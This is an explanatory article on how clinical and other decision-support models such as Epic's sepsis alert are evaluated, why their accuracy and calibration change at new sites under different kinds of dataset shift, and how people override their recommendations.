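# How decision-support models transfer to new settings, and how people override them

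## How a decision-support model produces a score and a person acts on it

A decision-support model is learned from data and produces a score or recommendation that informs a person's decision. That person is responsible for the outcome. Hospitals use such models to identify patients who may be getting worse, courts use them in bail decisions, and child-welfare agencies use them to choose which reports of neglect to investigate.

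A decision-support model that works well at the hospital, court or agency where its developers built it may work less well elsewhere. The people who receive its scores also sometimes follow wrong scores and ignore correct ones. Hospital alerts for sepsis are a good example for understanding both problems, because hundreds of US hospitals run the same commercial product and several research groups have published measurements of it.

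### From old records to an alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to a severe infection damages its own organs. Prompt antibiotics and fluids lower the risk of death, so hospitals want early warning. In 2022, Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released the second version of a model meant to provide that warning.

Developers build such a model from past hospital stays. For each stay, they need to know what the record contained at the time and whether the patient later developed sepsis. The second item, called the outcome label, depends heavily on how sepsis is defined. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version of Epic's model at four US health systems using criteria known as Sepsis-3. They counted a case when clinicians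 had taken a culture and given repeated antibiotics within a set window, and a standard score of organ function had worsened by at least two points around the same time. The label therefore depends partly on what clinicians did, and a patient with sepsis whom nobody cultured or treated is recorded as not having it.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) applied three definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 patient encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the northeastern United States. Sepsis occurred in 2.9%, 2.0% or 1.2% of encounters depending on the definition, and the model's measured accuracy changed too. Epic had relied on billing codes to define sepsis for the model's first version, a choice that a researcher quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool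 less accurate than claimed* called imprecise.

Once the stays are labeled, the developers train the model using an algorithm that searches for combinations of inputs that separate the stays with sepsis from the rest. Epic's second version is a set of gradient-boosted trees. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions about the patient. The algorithm fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, and the score comes from the sum of the trees' outputs. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model uses 66 inputs drawn from 900 candidates. The 66 inputs include age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, nursing assessments and medication. A hospital can also retrain the model on its own patients, as Mass General Brigham did with about 250,000 encounters from early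 2023.

The model computes a score between 0 and 100 for every patient every 15 minutes. A man on a ward might have a score of 12 at noon. At two o'clock a nurse records a fever and a fast pulse, the laboratory reports a high white-cell count, and his next score is 31. The tool raises an alert if the score is at or above a threshold. Epic recommended 25 as a starting point for evaluation, and each health system then sets its own. At a hospital that kept 25, an alert would appear in the man's record and prompt a clinician to consider treating him for sepsis. She might order cultures and start antibiotics, or look at him, decide that the fever has another cause, and dismiss the alert. After a dismissal, many hospitals mute further alerts on the same patient for some hours.

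A lower threshold catches more cases and interrupts people more often. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues found that a threshold of 9 would have caught 82% of sepsis cases. It would also have flagged 21% of all encounters, and only about one in nine of the flagged patients had sepsis.

### Measuring accuracy

The usual measures are all calculated from counts of four kinds of result. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates them with ADNEX, a model that estimates, before surgery, the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The data cover 894 women, and the threshold for recommending more extensive surgery is a 10% risk of malignancy.

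| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (risk of 10% or more) | 414 true positives | 164 false positives |
| Not flagged (risk below 10%) | 20 false negatives | 296 true negatives |

*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the model flags: 414 / (414 + 20), or 95%.

*Specificity* is the share of people without the condition whom the model leaves unflagged: 296 / (296 + 164), or 64%.

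*Positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of flagged people who are true cases: 414 / (414 + 164), or 72%.

Sensitivity and specificity measure how often the model is right among patients with and without the outcome, but a clinician does not know which group her patient is in when she decides. She does know that the model flagged the patient, so she can use the PPV, which is the proportion of flagged patients who have the outcome.

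Unlike those three measures, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not change with the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case. The 434 women with malignant tumours and the 460 with benign ones form 199,640 possible pairs, and ADNEX gave the higher risk to the woman with cancer in about 91% of them, an AUROC of 0.91. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

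AUROC uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure calibration, which is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 in 100 patients with a stated risk of 10% have the condition. ADNEX ranked women better than it estimated their risks. The women in the study had 23% more malignant tumours than the sum of the model's predicted risks. As an extreme example, Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX risk by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, because the women would stay in the same order. But no one would reach the 10% threshold, so the recommendation would be conservative surgery even for a woman who almost certainly has cancer.

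Milder versions occur with models that doctors use. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of ten-year heart-disease risk that an earlier study had tested on two million patients. The models ranked patients about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. QRISK2 was well calibrated, but NICE Framingham overstated risk, so at the customary 20% threshold it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2.

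Calibration matters because a risk threshold sets how many unnecessary interventions clinicians will accept for each necessary one. Recommending extensive ovarian surgery at a 10% risk means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. Clinicians from different countries put the acceptable threshold anywhere from 5% (nineteen to one) to 40% (three to two). If the stated risks are wrong, the hospital makes a different trade-off from the one its doctors agreed to, and they cannot tell from the screen. Epic's sepsis score gives them no probability to check. Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. The effect of a given score also varies between health systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Wong and colleagues had to set the threshold at 14 in one system and at 37 in another.

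### Why rare conditions produce more false alarms

PPV also depends on prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition in the first place. The formula is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose a sepsis model has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.90 at two hospitals. At one, 7.1% of patients develop sepsis, and at the other, 2.2% do. These are the highest and lowest rates that Wong and colleagues recorded. Among 1,000 patients at the first hospital, the model flags about 43 of the 71 with sepsis and about 93 of the 929 without it, so its PPV is about 31%. Among 1,000 patients at the second, it flags about 13 of the 22 with sepsis and about 98 of the 978 without it, so its PPV is about 12%.

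Dividing (1 − PPV) by PPV gives the number of false alerts for each true one, which is about 2.2 at the first hospital and 7.4 at the second. A nurse at the second hospital would see more than three times as many false alerts for each true one, even though the software has the same sensitivity and specificity at both.

Specificity also varies between hospitals. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, specificity was 0.88 at Oregon Health & Science University, where sepsis was most common, and 0.96 at MetroHealth in Cleveland, where it was rarest. The measured PPVs were therefore closer together than in the worked example, at 26% and 20%, or roughly three and four false alerts per true one. Dataset shift, a difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it is applied to, can change sensitivity and specificity as well as the sepsis rate. A hospital that knows only its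 own sepsis rate therefore cannot work out its alert burden from another hospital's published figures.

A model's measured accuracy also depends on whether it is calculated per hospital stay or per hour. A patient who stays four days receives nearly 400 scores. Tuttle and colleagues evaluated Epic's model at the three hospitals of Tufts Medicine, around Boston. Using the peak score from each stay, they found an AUROC of 0.86 and a PPV of 14.5%, or about six false alerts per true one. When they instead checked for each hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, AUROC fell to 0.62 and PPV to about 4%, or 24 false alerts per true one. The hourly figures are closer to what staff experience, since alerts reach them one at a time, but these figures depend on the choice of an eight-hour window. The unit of counting is therefore the first thing to check when comparing two published accuracy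 figures for this kind of tool.

### Where the test data come from

An accuracy figure is hard to interpret unless you know which patients the model was tested on. The *development data* are the records the model learned from, and it nearly always appears accurate on them. In *internal validation*, the developers test the model on other patients from the same population, for example by holding back a random fifth of the records. This shows whether the model has memorised noise in the development data, but not whether it will work in other settings.

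*External validation* tests an unchanged model on data from a site that did not contribute to its development. Medical statisticians often use the term more broadly, to include tests on later patients from the original site. Such tests can show that a model overestimates risk. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) describe how EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, performed across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. By the end of the period, in 2011, its average predicted risk was 7.6%, but 2.8% of patients died, although its ranking of patients had not systematically worsened. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that no model is ever validated once and for all, and that a hospital should run its own study before adopting one.

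Such a study is a *local validation*, a test at the site that intends to use the model, on that site's own data. A local validation can also be an external validation. Tufts's study was both, because it tested Epic's general version, which had not been trained on Tufts patients. Mass General Brigham and all four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues had each retrained the model on their own records before testing it. Their results describe the locally retrained versions and are not direct evidence of how the general version would have performed at those sites.

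In a *silent mode* test, the model scores live patients, but users do not see the output. Tufts and Mass General Brigham both ran their tests this way. Testers hide the output because a visible alert can change the data used to judge the alert. If an alert leads a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, those orders help create the label that counts the alert as correct. Wong and colleagues, who studied a live system, acknowledge that this may have inflated their accuracy figures, although sepsis rates at their sites stayed in line with earlier years. Methods for silent testing vary a good deal. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such evaluations published between 2015 and 2025 and no formal guidelines for conducting them. Most reported metrics such as AUROC and PPV, and far fewer checked the model's outputs against what on-site clinicians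 established about the patient. A silent test also cannot show how people will respond to alerts, because they do not see them.

### What an override can mean

An *override* is a user's decision that departs from the model's recommendation, such as dismissing a sepsis alert or starting treatment for a patient the model did not flag.

The man with the score of 31 may have a fever caused by a drug reaction. If the clinician recognises this and dismisses the alert, she catches an error and spares him treatment he does not need. If he does have sepsis and she dismisses the alert because the last six were false, she adds a mistake that the model had not made. She can also be right to override a correct score, for example if the man is dying of cancer and has asked for comfort care only, because the model estimates his chance of sepsis and does not account for his wishes about treatment.

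A log of dismissed alerts looks the same in all these cases, so the override rate alone is weak evidence of whether people are using a tool well. Counting how often the overrides turn out to be correct adds little. With a PPV of 12%, a clinician who dismissed every alert unread would be right 88% of the time, but would miss every patient the alerts could have helped her find. A low override rate may reflect automation bias, the habit of going along with a tool even when it is wrong, rather than good judgement. A high rate may reflect algorithm aversion, the rejection of advice more accurate than one's own.

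### The same structure in bail and child welfare

In many American courts, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial sees the Public Safety Assessment. It converts nine facts about the person's age, charges and record into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. A local table serves as the threshold, turning the scores into a recommendation. The judge may depart from it because she knows something the record lacks, such as a recent threat against a witness, or because she misjudges the defendant. She may also have an aim the scores don't address, as when she releases someone with a high score because he is the only carer for a small child. Outcomes are harder to observe here than in a hospital, because if the judge detains a defendant, nobody learns whether he would have come back to court. This problem is known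 as selective labels.

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a comparable tool in 2016 for calls to its child-abuse hotline. It uses county records to compute a score from 1 to 20 for the chance that the county will later remove the child from home, and a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. The county investigates the highest-scoring calls unless a supervisor overrides that default. The label has the same weakness as the sepsis label because removal is an agency action and only a stand-in for harm to the child. A screener who declines to investigate a high-scoring family may have heard on the call that the complaint is trivial, which the county's records could not show, or may have failed to recognise a child in danger.

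## Why a model's accuracy changes at a new site

If another county adopted Allegheny's screening tool unchanged, it might receive calls about a different mix of families. Severe neglect might also be rarer there, and its caseworkers might remove children from home in circumstances where Allegheny's would not. These are all dataset shifts, but they affect accuracy differently. A different mix of families can make the model worse at ranking cases even if its risk estimates stay correct, while a lower rate of neglect can make those estimates too high without changing how well the model ranks cases.

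### Ranking and calibration depend on different parts of the data

Let X stand for everything the model receives about a case, and let Y be 1 if the case has the outcome and 0 if it does not. P(X, Y) is the probability of each combination of inputs and outcome at a given site. It factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X) = P(Y) × P(X|Y)

P(X) describes the mix of cases the site sees. P(Y|X) is the risk for a case with particular inputs, which the model tries to estimate. P(Y) is the prevalence of the outcome. P(X|Y) describes how cases with and without the outcome look in the records.

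Calibration compares the model's predictions with P(Y|X). Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC depend on how the scores are spread among cases and among non-cases, and therefore on P(X|Y). *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) uses this difference to work out which measures stay the same under which shifts.

In a *covariate shift*, P(X) differs between two sites but P(Y|X) is the same. A family doctor and a diabetes clinic might both use a model that predicts ten-year risk of heart disease from age and diabetes status. The clinic sees far more people with diabetes, but a 60-year-old with diabetes has the same risk at either site. A perfectly calibrated model stays perfectly calibrated after such a shift, as long as the development data included every kind of patient seen at the new site.

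A model can rank patients much less accurately at a new site even if its predicted risks are still correct. Suppose a model sorts patients into two groups, with true risks of 2% and 30%. A general practice has 900 low-risk patients and 100 high-risk ones, and a specialist clinic has 100 and 900. The predicted risks are correct at both sites, but the AUROC, counting ties as half, is 0.78 at the practice and 0.56 at the clinic. Most of the clinic's patients receive the same predicted risk, so the model can't rank them against one another. If both sites flag the high-risk group, the PPV is 30% at each. With a finer score, the PPV would usually differ between sites, because it equals the average risk of the flagged patients, and those at one site may lie further above the threshold.

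Epic's sepsis model had an AUROC for predicting sepsis within eight hours of 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Dutta and colleagues give a similar explanation for this decline, which is that nearly everyone in intensive care is at high risk, so there is less to distinguish one patient from another.

Real models are never perfectly calibrated, and this weakens the guarantee. If a heart-disease model overstates risk only for people with diabetes, its average error will be larger at a diabetes clinic than at a general practice, even under a pure covariate shift.

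### Correcting for a different prevalence

In a *prevalence shift*, which machine-learning researchers call label shift, P(Y) differs between sites but P(X|Y) is the same. Among people with chest pain, heart attacks are more common at a cardiac centre than at a family practice. If a heart attack produces the same symptoms and ECG at both, a diagnostic model will have the same sensitivity, specificity and AUROC at both, but the risks it predicts will be wrong and its PPV will change.

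A site can correct the risks without retraining the model. Bayes' theorem gives the odds of the outcome for a patient with inputs x:

odds of Y given x = [P(Y=1) / P(Y=0)] × [P(x|Y=1) / P(x|Y=0)]

The first bracket is the prevalence written as odds. The second, the likelihood ratio, is how much more often these inputs occur in cases than in non-cases. It depends only on P(X|Y), so it carries over to the new site, and only the prevalence needs replacing:

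new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds)

In the earlier PPV example, 7.1% of patients at the first hospital and 2.2% at the second develop sepsis. If the second hospital used a model developed at the first, the predicted risks would need correcting for the lower prevalence. A predicted risk of 20% is odds of 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. The prevalence odds are 0.071/0.929 = 0.0764 at the first hospital and 0.022/0.978 = 0.0225 at the second, a ratio of 0.294. The patient's corrected odds are therefore 0.25 × 0.294 ≈ 0.074, which is a risk of about 6.9%. A doctor at the second hospital who relied on the uncorrected 20% would overestimate the patient's risk by a factor of almost three.

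The same multiplication explains why PPV fell from 31% to 12% between those hospitals. It does not change the order of the patients, so the AUROC stays the same.

The correction is valid only if P(X|Y) is the same at both sites. In the example of the general practice and the specialist clinic, prevalence is 4.8% at the practice and 27.2% at the clinic, entirely because the clinic sees more high-risk patients. The model's predicted risks are already correct at the clinic. Someone who noticed only the difference in prevalence and applied the formula would change a correct risk of 30% to an incorrect 76%.

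### When the same inputs carry a different risk

In a *concept shift*, P(Y|X) differs between sites. One hospital might start antibiotics at the first sign of infection, so fewer of its feverish patients develop sepsis than patients with identical records elsewhere. Neither of the guarantees above applies. If early treatment lowers everyone's risk by a similar proportion, the model will still rank patients roughly correctly but overstate their risks. If it helps only the patients with a fever, the ranking will be wrong as well. The PPV can rise or fall, and no formula predicts by how much, because the change depends on outcomes at the new site.

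Sites usually differ in more than one of these ways. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes such mixtures as the usual case in healthcare.

### Which shift to expect

Van Amsterdam suggests asking whether the inputs cause the outcome or result from it. A prognostic model predicts a future event from factors that contribute to it, such as age and cholesterol. Sites mostly differ in how common those factors are (a covariate shift), so ranking should vary between sites while calibration stays the same. A diagnostic model infers a disease from the symptoms it causes. Here the difference between sites is how common the disease is (a prevalence shift), so calibration should vary and ranking should stay the same. Sometimes a hidden factor causes both the input and the outcome, as smoking causes both yellow fingers and lung cancer.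 In that case, neither ranking nor calibration is guaranteed to stay the same.

Van Amsterdam checked part of this against a public registry of heart-disease models, using 1,170 external validations of 342 models. The measure was the change in each model's AUROC as a share of its original margin over 0.5, so a fall from 0.80 to 0.74 counts as a 20% loss. These changes had about eight times as much variance for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1), which is the direction the theory predicts. However, only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models, and the prediction about calibration remains untested because the registry had no calibration figures.

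Many models use both causes and effects of the outcome as inputs. In a sepsis model, age and earlier diagnoses affect the chance of sepsis, while a fever and a high white-cell count result from it. Systematic reviews of diagnostic tests have found that sensitivity and specificity often vary with prevalence, which would not happen if P(X|Y), the distribution of inputs given the outcome, stayed fixed.

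The theory implies that when a model's ranking and calibration both hold up at a second site, the two sites may have been too similar to test whether the model is robust. A diagnostic model that keeps its AUROC while its calibration changes has passed a harder test, because the change in calibration is a sign that the sites differed.

### Differences in what sites measure, and when

In the formulas, X has the same meaning everywhere. In practice, a blood test result is in the record because somebody ordered the test, usually for a reason. Doctors often order a lactate test when they suspect sepsis, so the existence of a result suggests that a doctor may have suspected it. If a second hospital measured lactate in every patient on arrival, the existence of a result there would no longer suggest this.

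*Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues, 2025) separates what staff could observe about a patient from what they record. When two hospitals order tests on different schedules, the recorded P(X) and P(Y|X) both differ, even if their patients and diseases are identical.

How quickly a hospital produces blood test results can determine whether a model gives a usable score. The second version of Epic's sepsis model is unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, and some hospitals produce one faster than others. Wong and colleagues had to exclude between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases at each of the four health systems they studied because those patients met the sepsis criteria within the first hour and without a blood count.

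The most detailed measurements of how well such patterns transfer come from Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*. Pike trained models on 7,762 patients from one Boston hospital to predict, 48 hours after admission to intensive care, which patients would die in hospital. Pike tested the models unchanged on 21,682 later patients from the same hospital and on 43,878 patients from 204 other hospitals. The simplest models used mainly the latest value of each measurement, such as heart rate or creatinine. To these, Pike added summaries of how the values had changed over the 48 hours, and then features recording when and how often staff had taken each measurement.

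| Inputs | AUROC, later patients at the same hospital | AUROC, 204 other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Latest values | 0.849 | 0.790 |
| Latest values and trends | 0.870 | 0.819 |
| Latest values, trends and measurement timing | 0.876 | 0.818 |

The trends improved prediction in both settings. The timing features gave a small further gain at the original hospital but no clear gain elsewhere. Pike's main measure was log loss, a penalty that is larger when a model gives a lower probability to what happened. When each of the 204 hospitals counted equally, adding the timing features raised log loss by 0.0034 (95% confidence interval 0.0004 to 0.0064). This increase was small compared with the 0.014 reduction from the trends.

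Pike's reverse experiment suggests that developers need not leave measurement timing out. Models trained on the multi-hospital data benefited from the timing features, both at hospitals outside their training data and at the Boston hospital. They still benefited when Pike cut the training set to 7,762 patients to match the size of the original one. Adding the later Boston patients to the original training data produced no clear benefit at other hospitals. Variety in measurement habits therefore seems to matter more than the number of patients. The evidence is not conclusive, because the Boston and multi-hospital databases also differ in their patients and in how they define some variables. Pike had to leave out the Glasgow Coma Scale, a standard score of consciousness, because the two databases coded it differently.

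Pike also tested timing directly by deleting about three quarters of the measurements from each record. The versions kept the same number of measurements per patient but differed in which ones. Keeping measurements spread across the 48 hours, instead of a random selection, lowered log loss by 0.043 for models with timing features and by 0.007 for models with trends only. Deleting the final 12 hours, instead of the same number of measurements at random, raised log loss by 0.032 and 0.007, respectively. Within the multi-hospital data, retraining on thinned records made the timing features useful again, although the retrained models did worse on complete records. The deletions were artificial, whereas staff on a real ward skip measurements mainly for patients who look well, so the gaps themselves would carry information.

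Jeanselme and colleagues tested whether ignoring measurement patterns makes a model easier to transfer. They used data from 31,692 patients at the same Boston hospital and treated the weekend as a new site, because staff order fewer tests then for patients who go on to do well. They compared models trained on weekday admissions with models trained on weekend admissions, testing both on the same weekend patients. The gap in ranking accuracy between the weekday and weekend versions, on a scale like that of AUROC, was 0.016 for a model that ignored the timing of tests. It was 0.011 both for a model that received the timing as an input and for the researchers' own design, which learns to predict the next round of tests as well as survival. It was 0.017 for a simpler model that received only each test's latest result and the number of times staff had run it.

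Jeanselme and colleagues conclude that ignoring these patterns harms transfer. The differences between their results are too small to establish this, given standard deviations of around 0.01, but the results also don't support the common practice of discarding the patterns to make a model safer to use at a new site.

### Differences in what counts as the outcome

The definition of the outcome, Y, can also change. A 2021 review, *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning*, contrasts sepsis with death in hospital, which varies in frequency between hospitals but hardly at all in definition. Dutta and colleagues tested the same model scores, from the same patients and records, against three definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.94 under the criteria for US hospital quality reporting, 0.89 under Sepsis-3, the definition used to train the model, and 0.85 under the Centers for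 Disease Control and Prevention's surveillance definition.

Agreeing on Sepsis-3 does not fully solve the problem. Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, found that small differences in how researchers apply the definition had large effects on predictive performance. A meta-analysis of emergency-department models, *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments*, treats different sepsis definitions as different prediction targets. On that view, a lower AUROC under Sepsis-3 may reflect a harder task rather than a worse model.

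Definitions also change over time. COVID-19 had no diagnosis code until April 2020, so hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress. In bail data, a "new arrest" depends on how heavily the police patrol a neighbourhood as well as on what the defendant does.

When two sites define an outcome differently, the difference looks like a concept shift in the data, because cases with the same inputs have different recorded outcomes. Rescaling the scores to fit the new labels would make the model look calibrated again, even if those labels don't describe what the hospital wants to prevent. The people who run the model have to decide whether the labels fit that goal before they adjust any numbers.

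A model's inputs sometimes include part of the definition of the disease it is meant to detect. Researchers usually define diabetes by blood sugar, diabetes medication or an earlier diagnosis, and a model that receives blood sugar and medication data can simply learn to reproduce the definition. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *CardioMeta*, removed such inputs before training a model on a US health survey to detect diabetes, high blood pressure and heart disease. Its accuracy still fell clearly when they applied it to hospital records. Diabetes was more common in the hospital data than in the survey data used for development (31.8% against 13.7%), the typical share of missing values was higher (about 22% against 8%), and the labels came partly from billing codes instead of interviews.

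### Shortcuts

A *shortcut* is an input that predicts the outcome in the development data because of a local practice or circumstance. It can make a model look excellent in internal validation, because the test patients come from the same place.

The classic examples are in medical imaging. Dermatologists often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole, and the ink shows in photographs. Studies from 2019 and 2020 found that skin-cancer models could rely on these marks, or on rulers in the picture, instead of the mole. A mark can also reveal where a photograph was taken. If a clinic has its own style of marking and receives more referrals for suspected cancer than others, the style alone will predict cancer. The prediction fails at a clinic whose dermatologists mark all moles or none.

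Later research has concentrated on removing shortcuts, and Butler and colleagues describe two ways to do this. Developers can paint out the marks with image-generation software, check whether the prediction changes, and then train only on clean images. They can also gather images from several hospitals, group them by the kinds of marks they contain, and train the model to rely on features that predict cancer in every group. Either way, it is an open question for each task how much accuracy remains once the marks no longer help.

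Hospital records contain shortcuts that are harder to see, and the most important is treatment. A patient on antibiotics is usually one whom a doctor already suspects of having an infection. According to the University of Michigan, the first version of Epic's sepsis model used antibiotics as an input, and its developers dated the onset of sepsis from the moment clinicians intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. An earlier study that Dutta and colleagues cite found that the model's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when only scores from before treatment were counted.

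The second version depends less on treatment. In Dutta and colleagues' data, its AUROC under the Sepsis-3 definition did not fall when they kept only scores from before the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first lactate order. Some of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis may therefore come from doctors' suspicions, although restricting the scores also changes which patients the evaluation includes.

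The way a hospital chooses its patients can also create a shortcut. Butler and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts readmission for heart failure. Suppose that severe asthma and heart failure are unrelated in the general population, but either can put someone in hospital. A specialist hospital with strict admission rules takes patients with moderate heart failure if they also have severe asthma, but takes patients without asthma only if their heart failure is worse. Among admitted patients, asthma therefore goes with milder heart failure, and the model learns to predict a lower risk of readmission for patients with asthma. A community hospital with looser admission rules will not have the same pattern, so the model will underestimate the risk for its patients with asthma.

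### Drawing how the data arise

In all these cases, a relationship held at one site because of how people there worked. The causal approach tries to identify such relationships before the model moves. Developers draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, including unrecorded causes. They add a marker for the site and draw arrows from it to whatever they expect to differ between sites. Finally, they look for inputs whose connection to the outcome does not depend on anything the site marker affects.

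Butler and colleagues apply this to a model that predicts severe dementia within two years from a blood or spinal-fluid marker called p-tau217 and whether the patient is prescribed the drug donepezil. The loss of nerve cells, which nobody measures directly, affects the marker, the prescription and how severe the dementia becomes. The site affects only the prescription, because some clinics prescribe donepezil at the first symptoms and others wait until the disease is advanced. A model trained at a clinic that waits will learn that a prescription means severe dementia is close. At a clinic that prescribes early, it will raise false alarms about patients who have years of milder symptoms ahead.

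The diagram gives the developers a reason to drop the prescription and use only the marker. The model would then be somewhat less accurate at the original clinic, but its predictions should hold at others. If data from the new clinic are available in advance, the developers could instead keep the prescription and adjust for the different policy.

The same change in the data can have different causes that need different remedies. Suppose patients with a recorded pulse of 110 have sepsis less often at a new hospital than at the old one. If the new hospital's monitors read ten beats too high, the remedy is to subtract ten from each reading. If its doctors treat patients with a fast pulse sooner, so that fewer of them develop sepsis, the readings are correct. Subtracting ten would then introduce an error, and the model needs new risk estimates instead. If the hospital admits more people whose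 pulse is fast for harmless reasons, the model needs an adjustment for who gets admitted. A table of pulse readings and outcomes could look identical in all three cases.

Butler and colleagues use an invented case like the first of these to show how a standard correction can fail. In it, researchers try importance weighting, which retrains the model with extra weight on the development patients who most resemble those at the new hospital. The weighting barely helps because the two hospitals use different monitoring equipment, so the same reading can mean different things at each, and weighting patients does not correct for that.

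Knowing what caused a shift is most useful when local outcomes are scarce, or when the practices behind the data are likely to change again. A hospital with enough outcomes of its own could re-estimate the risks from local data without drawing a causal diagram, whatever the reason for the shift, and that would often work for a while. But if the cause was a faulty monitor, the new model would be fitted to its faulty readings, and the risks would be wrong again once engineers repaired it.

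The causal diagram is also hard to draw. Someone has to know why staff at both sites order each test, how they decide whom to admit and treat, and which unrecorded factors affect both the inputs and the outcome. A hospital buying a commercial model will seldom know this about the places where the vendor developed it. Butler and colleagues' remedy for the asthma problem is to weight each patient by the inverse of the probability of admission, which requires data on people the hospital did not admit. They acknowledge that causal diagrams of real systems are often incomplete or wrong, and that changes in staffing, policy targets or professional habits may be impossible to draw.

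There is also little evidence that the approach improves transfer. The three case studies in Butler and colleagues' paper are worked examples without measured results. In earlier studies that Jeanselme and colleagues review, several general techniques for training transferable models did not improve predictions of death across intensive-care units at different hospitals, or across years at one hospital. The advice to use only stable relationships can also exclude useful inputs. Measurement timing depends heavily on local habit, yet in Pike's multi-hospital models it improved predictions at hospitals that had contributed no training data.

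## Measured performance of deployed models outside their development sites

The first version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2018, was a weighted sum of items from the patient's record, with the same weights at every hospital. Epic developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and the company's own tests at three sites gave an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. Because hundreds of hospitals ran the same formula on different patients, version 1 is an unusually clear test of how well a model transfers.

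### Version 1 in Michigan and Houston

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's medical centre, which had contributed no development data. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (7%). The model's AUROC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, within Epic's suggested range of 5 to 8, it flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) and missed 1,709 of the patients with sepsis (67%).

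The model flagged the other 843 patients with sepsis, who made up 12% of all the patients it flagged (its PPV). Only 183 of the 843 had not received timely antibiotics, so staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find one whose care the alert might have sped up.

Press coverage has sometimes misread the AUROC. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* says that the adult model "correctly flags sepsis risk only 63% of the time". The 63% is the AUROC, the share of pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without in which the model gave the patient with sepsis the higher risk score. The model flagged 33% of the patients with sepsis, and 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition. It classified about 80% of all hospitalisations correctly, but a model that never raised an alert would have classified 93% correctly.

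Epic responded that a higher threshold, with fewer false positives, would suit attending physicians and nurses. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of alerts, but it would also have missed more than 67% of cases and left the AUROC unchanged.

Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's own figures probably comes from Epic's use of billing codes and treatment times to define sepsis and its onset. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told the University of Michigan that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the clinically meaningful one. Dutta and colleagues cite a study of version 1 at another hospital that used diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range. Both the hospital and the definition differed, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

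The timing of the scores matters at least as much. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) recorded each patient's highest score up to each of three moments in 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
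| Only those before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The top row counts alerts on patients who already had sepsis as correct. In the bottom row, the PPV is about the same as the overall sepsis rate of 4.9%, so an alert gave almost no information to a doctor who had not yet suspected sepsis. Most patients with sepsis go unsuspected only briefly. In 85% of cases, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a culture or a lactate test before the patient met the criteria. Some of the decline may be because any model has less data to work with early in a stay.

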